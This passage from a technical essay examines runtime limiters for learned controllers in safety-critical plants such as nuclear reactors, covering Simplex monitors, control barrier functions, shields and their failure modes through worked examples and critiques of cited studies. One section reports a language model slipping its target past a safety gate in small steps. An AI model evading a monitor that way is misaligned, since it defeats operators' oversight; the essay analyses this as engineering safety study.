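D ≤ mS/T.

With a margin of 0.2 metres and an 8-second cutoff, the inlet can pass the full 0.05 cubic metres a second. If the cutoff took 40 seconds, the limit would be 0.01, too low for any controller to meet a demand of 0.03. The owner could restore the lost authority by fitting a faster cutoff or a taller tank. An aircraft in flight allows much less scope for such changes. The elevator authority that let the A330 escape a stall was also enough to throw unrestrained passengers out of their seats.

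Another solution is to let the network make only small corrections. Suppose an ordinary controller sets the inlet flow to match demand, and the network can add or subtract at most 0.003 cubic metres a second. If the network's correction stuck at the maximum and the ordinary controller did not compensate, the level would take more than two minutes to rise by 0.2 metres. The network could still improve steady running, but it could do little during a large disturbance. That may be acceptable, because the network is most likely to make errors then, but it defeats the purpose if the owner wanted the network mainly to handle disturbances.

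A runtime limiter can be less restrictive if it gives the network wide authority when the tank is half full and very little when the tank is nearly full. Choosing among such arrangements is an architectural decision, and Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine how common architectural patterns from conventional aviation systems affect safety and safety assurance when designers add machine learning.

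The nuclear regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, and say that AI may complicate an otherwise straightforward system. They are more relaxed about using AI when the worst outcome is mild. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glove box might damage the containment, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers would avoid, in which case the robot can have all the authority it needs.

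Existing plants also give ordinary controllers a lot of authority. If a safety report already accepts the consequences of one feedwater valve opening fully, the owner can replace that valve's controller with a network without restricting the valve further, as long as the accepted analysis also covers disturbed starting states and rapid valve movement. The objection is much stronger for a network that coordinates all four valves. Coordination may be the main reason to use a network there, but the single-valve analysis does not bound the effects of moving several valves together. The owner would have to show that the plant can withstand the worst combination, or limit each valve separately and accept that the network can do less.

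## Limiting a learned controller while it runs

A fixed limit on the inlet flow is enough for the tank because the level stops rising when the flow stops. Many other systems keep moving after the command ends, so the largest safe command depends on the plant's current state. A runtime limiter checks each command against that state and alters or replaces the unsafe ones.

### Stopping a cart in time

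Suppose a learned controller drives a cart towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and the motor can accelerate or brake the cart at no more than 1 metre per second squared. This fixed output limit does not prevent a collision, because the cart keeps rolling even if the controller commands nothing.

A limiter can apply the brakes, but it takes 0.2 seconds to switch them on. In the worst case, the controller accelerates during that delay. The cart then covers

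2 × 0.2 + ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.42 metres

and reaches 2.2 metres a second. Braking from that speed takes 2.2 seconds at an average of 1.1 metres a second, which is another 2.42 metres. The cart therefore needs 2.84 metres to stop.

Tightening the output limit increases the distance the cart needs to stop, because the same limit weakens the brakes. If the motor can speed up or slow down the cart by at most 0.5 metres per second squared, the cart needs 4.82 metres.

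The safe set contains the states from which some command can still prevent the cart from hitting the wall. If d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, these are the states with d ≥ v²/2. At 2 metres a second, the safe set starts 2 metres from the wall, but a limiter with a 0.2-second delay has to act at 2.84 metres. If the limiter acts only when the cart is 2.5 metres away, the cart is still in the safe set at that point but will hit the wall at about 0.8 metres a second.

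A limiter that checks the cart only every 0.1 seconds has to count that interval as extra delay, which raises 2.84 metres to 3.29.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simple one that engineers have verified. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely and updating systems while they ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In each control period:

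1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce by the time a switch could take effect.
3. If the simple controller could still recover the plant from that state, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over until the plant is well inside its limits.

This works because, when the monitor rejects a command, the plant is still in a state that passed the previous check, so the simple controller can recover it. The monitor needs a correct model of the plant and a correct list of the states from which the simple controller can recover it, but no information about how the learned controller works.

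That list is usually smaller than the safe set. If the verified controller for the cart brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the monitor has to switch to it 5.26 metres from the wall instead of 2.84, and the learned controller can no longer be used between those two distances.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this loss by keeping several simple controllers, each able to recover from different states. The learned controller may keep running as long as one of them could take over. Their method does the heavy calculation during design, so the monitor mostly checks whether a state is on a list.

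### Making the smallest correction

A control barrier function does not replace the learned controller. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or more in the states they want to keep the plant in. The limiter then finds the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −a h(x),

where a is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e⁻ᵃᵗ after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

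For the cart, ignoring the delay, h can be the distance left after full braking, d − v²/2. If u is the acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt = −v − vu, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a h/v − 1.

The table gives the result at 2 metres a second with a = 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | Commands the limiter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m or more | 4 or more | Any |
| 5 m | 3 | Accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² |
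| 4 m | 2 | Hold speed or brake |
| 3 m | 1 | Brake at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 2 m | 0 | Full braking only |

If the learned controller outputs a command of 0.3 at 5 metres, the limiter doesn't change it, but at 4 metres it reduces the same command to zero. Increasing a makes the limiter intervene later and more abruptly. With a = 5, the limiter would allow full acceleration until the cart was 2.8 metres from the wall. To account for the 0.2-second delay, the designer would calculate h from the worst state the cart could reach in that time, which makes h zero at 2.84 metres instead of 2.

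With several actuators, the limiter must solve a small optimisation problem in every control period. The problem is quick to solve if the commands affect the plant's rate of change in proportion to their size. Jäger and colleagues warn that for other plants it is hard to solve within a guaranteed time. They add that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators.

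### Blocking actions that break a rule

A shield starts from a formal rule. One rule in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, requires a mine's pump to run at the next step whenever the water is high. Engineers also supply a model that lists the plant's possible states and what each action does in each state. A computer marks the states that break the rule, then repeatedly marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked one, until it finds no more. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

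Suppose the cart can change speed by 1 metre a second in each one-second step. If it is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres a second, the shield allows it to hold its speed, because a step later it will be 2 metres away and can still stop. If it is 3 metres away at the same speed, holding that speed would leave it 1 metre from the wall and unable to stop in time, so the shield allows only braking.

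Some shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated tests in which the shield blocked actions whose calculated risk exceeded 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The program being trained still broke the rule a few times, but without a shield it kept doing so throughout training.

The main difficulty is the number of states. A grid of 1,000 distances and 50 speeds has 50,000 states, which a computer can handle easily, but a grid of ten measurements with 100 values each would have 10²⁰, which is too many to handle.

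| | Simplex | Control barrier function | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Plant state, proposed command | Plant state, proposed command | Current state on a list, possible actions |
| Guarantee | The simple controller can always take over in time | h stays at or above zero | The plant never breaks the rule, or does so with limited probability |
| Main assumptions | Correct model, verified simple controller, known delay | Correct model, suitable h, actuators strong enough | The model includes everything that can happen |
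| Computing before use | Heavy, to find the recoverable states | Finding h can be hard | Heavy, grows quickly with the number of measurements |
| Computing in operation | A prediction and a check | An optimisation in every period | Often a look-up |

### Experiments on simulated reactors

The most detailed reactor experiment is a simulation of load-following, in which a pressurised water reactor changes power to match demand. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) describes networks trained to imitate an optimiser that decides how much boron or pure water to inject. Boron absorbs neutrons, so these injections change the reactor's power. The power imbalance between the two halves of the core had to stay within 5% of a reference value.

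They then added a check similar to Simplex. A simulation runs the network's plan for the next 30 minutes, and if the plan would break the limit at any minute, the optimiser takes over. They repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points and tested each network on 500 simulated runs of 48 hours each. Another 175 runs contained sudden reversals of demand that were absent from training. The table shows averages. Cost measures how far the power distribution strayed from its reference.

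| Controller | Familiar runs within the limit | Cost | Unfamiliar runs within the limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Standard network | 94.2% | 1.17 | 10.2% | 4.71 |
| Standard network with check | 99.8% | 1.09 | 98.7% | 1.26 |
| Improved network | 97.4% | 1.07 | 24.8% | 2.89 |
| Improved network with check | 99.9% | 1.05 | 98.6% | 1.14 |

The check made the most difference in unfamiliar conditions. It also lowered the cost, because the optimiser controls the reactor better than the networks do. But the check slowed the improved network from 15 times faster than the optimiser on familiar runs to about 7 times faster.

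Beja-Battais and colleagues chose runs on which the optimiser succeeded, so its perfect score is not evidence of its reliability. The optimiser is also an unusual fallback, because a Simplex design normally switches to something simpler than the learned controller, and this optimiser can take up to a minute to find an answer. The check cannot guarantee that an acceptable plan will always exist later, which may be why some runs still broke the limit.

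In *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, Park used a control barrier function on a simulated small reactor. The function enforced limits on the margin before boiling insulates the fuel, the fuel cladding temperature, and the rate of power change, which could not exceed 5% a minute. The calculation took less than a millisecond, and the function intervened in under 2% of steps during steady running and about 15% during rapid changes. The complete controller's accumulated tracking error was about three-quarters lower than a conventional controller's.

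Park reports no safety violations, but this is little evidence of the limiter's effect. The conventional controller had none either, and its boiling margin never fell below 2.58, against a limit of 1.3. The learned controller without the limiter stayed above 2.43. The learned controller with the limiter came closest to the limit, at 2.15, partly because Park made its rod control more aggressive, expecting the limiter to contain any overshoot.

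It also looks doubtful that the limiter enforced the limit on power changes. If demand drops suddenly by 20% and power may change by only 5% a minute, the reactor needs four minutes to catch up. Two such steps would produce a root-mean-square tracking error of about 4.6% over the 3,000-second test, but Park reports 1.5%. Either demand did not change in steps or the limiter did not enforce the limit. Park bases the claim of no violations on the boiling margin alone.

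A limiter can also act on targets instead of valves and rods. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025), a learned controller chooses the power target for a simulated salt-cooled reactor, partly to reduce wear on its pumps. A reference governor then adjusts any target that would break limits on pump flow or temperature. Ordinary controllers move the equipment, so the learned controller never commands it directly.

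### A test on a physical robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their Simplex design on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The learned controller imitated another controller's driving, and the simple controllers were two versions of a standard path-following method. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and that the design protected it from the learned controller's errors.

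In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, the monitor needed to look only one step ahead. A more realistic simulation, in which the robot did not follow those equations exactly, showed how far ahead the monitor had to look, and tests on the physical robot roughly confirmed the result. A reactor's owner could likewise compare simulation with plant behavior for small disturbances, but could hardly run a real plant to the edge of its limits to check a prediction.

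The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case is nearly 150 times the average, so a system designed to allow only for the average delay could miss its deadline.

Limiters do not always reduce performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on simulated tasks with a limiter in place throughout. The controllers broke no limits during training and ended up performing at least as well as those trained without a limiter. Oh and colleagues recommend using the limiter that leaves the controller the most freedom.

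### Unwanted intervention

A limiter that overrides a safe command causes a spurious operation. It needs enough authority to overrule the learned controller, so it may be able to move the same valves just as far. If a limiter wrongly calculates that four steam generators are overfilling, it can shut all four feedwater valves. Engineers therefore have to include the limiter's actions in the list of unwanted actions. Even a low error rate can matter. A limiter that makes ten checks a second makes about 315 million a year, so if one check in a million wrongly blocked a command, the limiter would block about 315 safe commands a year.

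The best evidence on limiting a learned controller while it runs is *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a single-author preprint. A language model proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before accepting a target, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. If the target failed, the gate kept the last one it had accepted. In 200 runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals.

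| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong target with the specified one | 318 |
| Replaced the specified target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because the gate had not yet accepted any target | 51 |

Most of the blocks occurred because the specified purity of 99% was also one of the gate's upper limits, so the gate classified a product as unsafe when it was purer by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Under one set of operating conditions, this ended all 50 runs at the first proposal, even though the column was behaving well.

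The overlap between target and limit accounted for 534 of the 590 blocks, so it must have accounted for at least 262 of the 318 wrong targets, which Rosenthal describes as harmful. Blocking them kept the column closer to its target, but it is weak evidence that the gate prevented danger.

The gate also missed the start of a real problem. In some runs, the language model gradually adopted the column's drifting purity as its new target, in steps small enough to pass the 30-minute check. By the time the gate intervened, its last accepted target had drifted too, so it rejected the model's attempt to return to the right one. The gate still limited the drift, reducing the 95th percentile of accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77 in the conditions where this happened most. However, a conventional controller without a language model had an error of about 0.38 by the same measure, and adding one line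 to the model's instructions stopped the drift in all ten test runs.

### How the guarantee breaks

The proofs behind these limiters apply only when their assumptions hold, and fairly small errors can violate those assumptions. In the table, the limiter brakes the cart when it calculates that the wall is 2.84 metres away.

| Error | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 m | 0 |
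| Brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 | 3.45 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Sensor reads 0.5 m too far | 2.84 m, but only 2.34 m remain | 1.0 m/s |
| Delay is 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s | 4.25 m | 1.7 m/s |

The weak brakes are an example of a wrong plant model. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, say that the need for accurate dynamics restricts the use of barrier functions. Their limiter learns its model from data instead, and they report no violations in balancing a pole on a cart, a standard test problem. The limiter then depends on the data, which may not cover rare plant conditions. Park's limiter has a further weakness. The neural network that predicts the plant's response for it also helps train and run the controller, so an error in that network could make both the limiter and the controller act wrongly.

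If the limiter and the learned controller share a sensor, one false reading can both cause an unsafe command and make the limiter accept it. MCAS had no such limiter, but one that used the same angle-of-attack sensor would have accepted its commands. A separate sensor costs little compared with the rest of the system, and probably makes the limiter more independent than a better algorithm would.

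Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. If a second cart follows close behind and can brake only gently, braking hard enough to miss the wall causes a collision from behind. An optimiser required to satisfy both limits finds no solution, and its output depends on how someone programmed that case. Designers therefore need to decide in advance which limit the controller may exceed. Beja-Battais and colleagues tested 500 runs in which even the optimiser could not stay within the limit, and the checked networks exceeded it by about as much as the optimiser did.

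Designers of shields can try to rule out such dead ends. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as non-blocking if every choice it permits leads only to states in which it still permits at least one choice. This keeps the shield from running out of permitted choices, but only if its model of the plant is right.

A limiter also needs a safe action to fall back on. The cart can safely stay stopped, but a large reactor still produces roughly 200 megawatts of heat just after a trip and needs cooling. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a shield for a learned program that rearranges an industrial computer network to confuse attackers. When the shield rejects a change, the network stays as it is for a while. Holding a feedwater valve in place is much riskier, because demand for water keeps changing.

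Removing the learned command can be safer than freezing it. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* (2025) reports on a learned signal that adjusts a conventional controller in a nuclear plant. The system performed well when the signal disappeared and less well when it stuck at one value, but the conventional controller kept the plant stable in both cases. Removal is an option only if a working controller remains.

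Finally, the limiter can contain defects. During testing, Rosenthal had to add a small tolerance because rounding errors of about one part in 100 million made the gate treat a column exactly on target as unsafe. If four feedwater controllers use copies of one limiter, such a defect can affect all four valves at once and undo the benefit of segmentation.

Some researchers now train the limiter as well. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yin, Lu and colleagues keep the structure of an optimisation problem so that they can still certify the result mathematically. A limiter that keeps learning is harder to assess. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), updating the shield reduced performance in three of the test environments until the controller adapted.

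### Crediting a limiter like reactor protection

Unlike an independent protection system, the limiters in these experiments mostly use the controller's own measurements, rely on a model of the whole plant instead of a few fixed setpoints, and intervene often.

Reliability is much harder to claim when the check intervenes often. In the reactor experiment, the check rejected the network's plan in about 1.6% of steps. If the network makes a decision every minute, that is 45 rejections in each 48-hour run, or about 8,200 in a year of continuous load-following. Even if the check failed only once in 10,000 demands, ONR's limit for a computer-based safety system, it would miss nearly one unsafe plan a year.

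The measured results are worse, with between 0.1% and 0.2% of the familiar runs breaking the limit despite the check. That is about once in three to five years, similar to the failure rate ONR assumes for an ordinary computer-based control system. The figure does not support treating the check as a protection system, although breaking this limit is not itself an accident and a real reactor would have separate protection.

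To credit a limiter in the same way, an owner would first have to show that it is independent, with its own sensors, processor and power supply, and outputs that the learned controller cannot override. The proof would have to account for the largest plausible errors in the plant model, sensors and timing, and show that a safe command exists in every operating mode, including start-up and disturbed states. The owner would need measurements from the plant to support those error figures, because a simulation cannot reveal a mistake in its own equations.

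A simple limiter is far easier to test. The cart's limiter uses only distance and speed. If each comes from a 12-bit converter and the limiter has no memory, there are about 16.8 million input combinations, and a tester running 1,000 a second could try them all in under five hours. The reactor check uses 52 numbers describing the plant and the expected demand, so testing every combination is impossible.

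Statistical testing is practical for a complex limiter because the limiter acts so often. A claim of 1 in 10,000 requires the 46,000 failure-free demands calculated earlier. At 45 demands per run, about 1,000 simulated runs would provide them in roughly 13 hours of computing. But many demands within a run are closely related, so the owner would need more runs. At the reported rate, one or two in every thousand runs would break the limit. Retraining the controller changes the demands it makes on the limiter, so the owner would then have to repeat the tests.

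The owner would also need to estimate how often the limiter intervenes needlessly, and show that the worst such intervention stays within the plant's limits. None of the experiments provides all this evidence.

An owner need not take credit for the limiter if the existing protection stays in place and the limiter only reduces how often that protection has to act. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced that a reinforcement-learning model had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The commands came from Idaho and moved an auxiliary control rod. This demonstration also relied on existing protection, since the reactor's own safety controls could always override the commands.

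PUR-1 is an undemanding test. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a core with 16 fuel elements and three control rods, cooled by natural circulation, so it has no coolant pumps for a controller to stop. GAIN (2026), a United States Department of Energy programme, published slides for a related Purdue project that show a separate device with its own actuator next to the three control rods. The team made only small power adjustments, and the announcement does not say whether the safety controls ever intervened. If the auxiliary rod can add only a little reactivity, engineers can bound its worst movement without knowing anything about the model that commands it.
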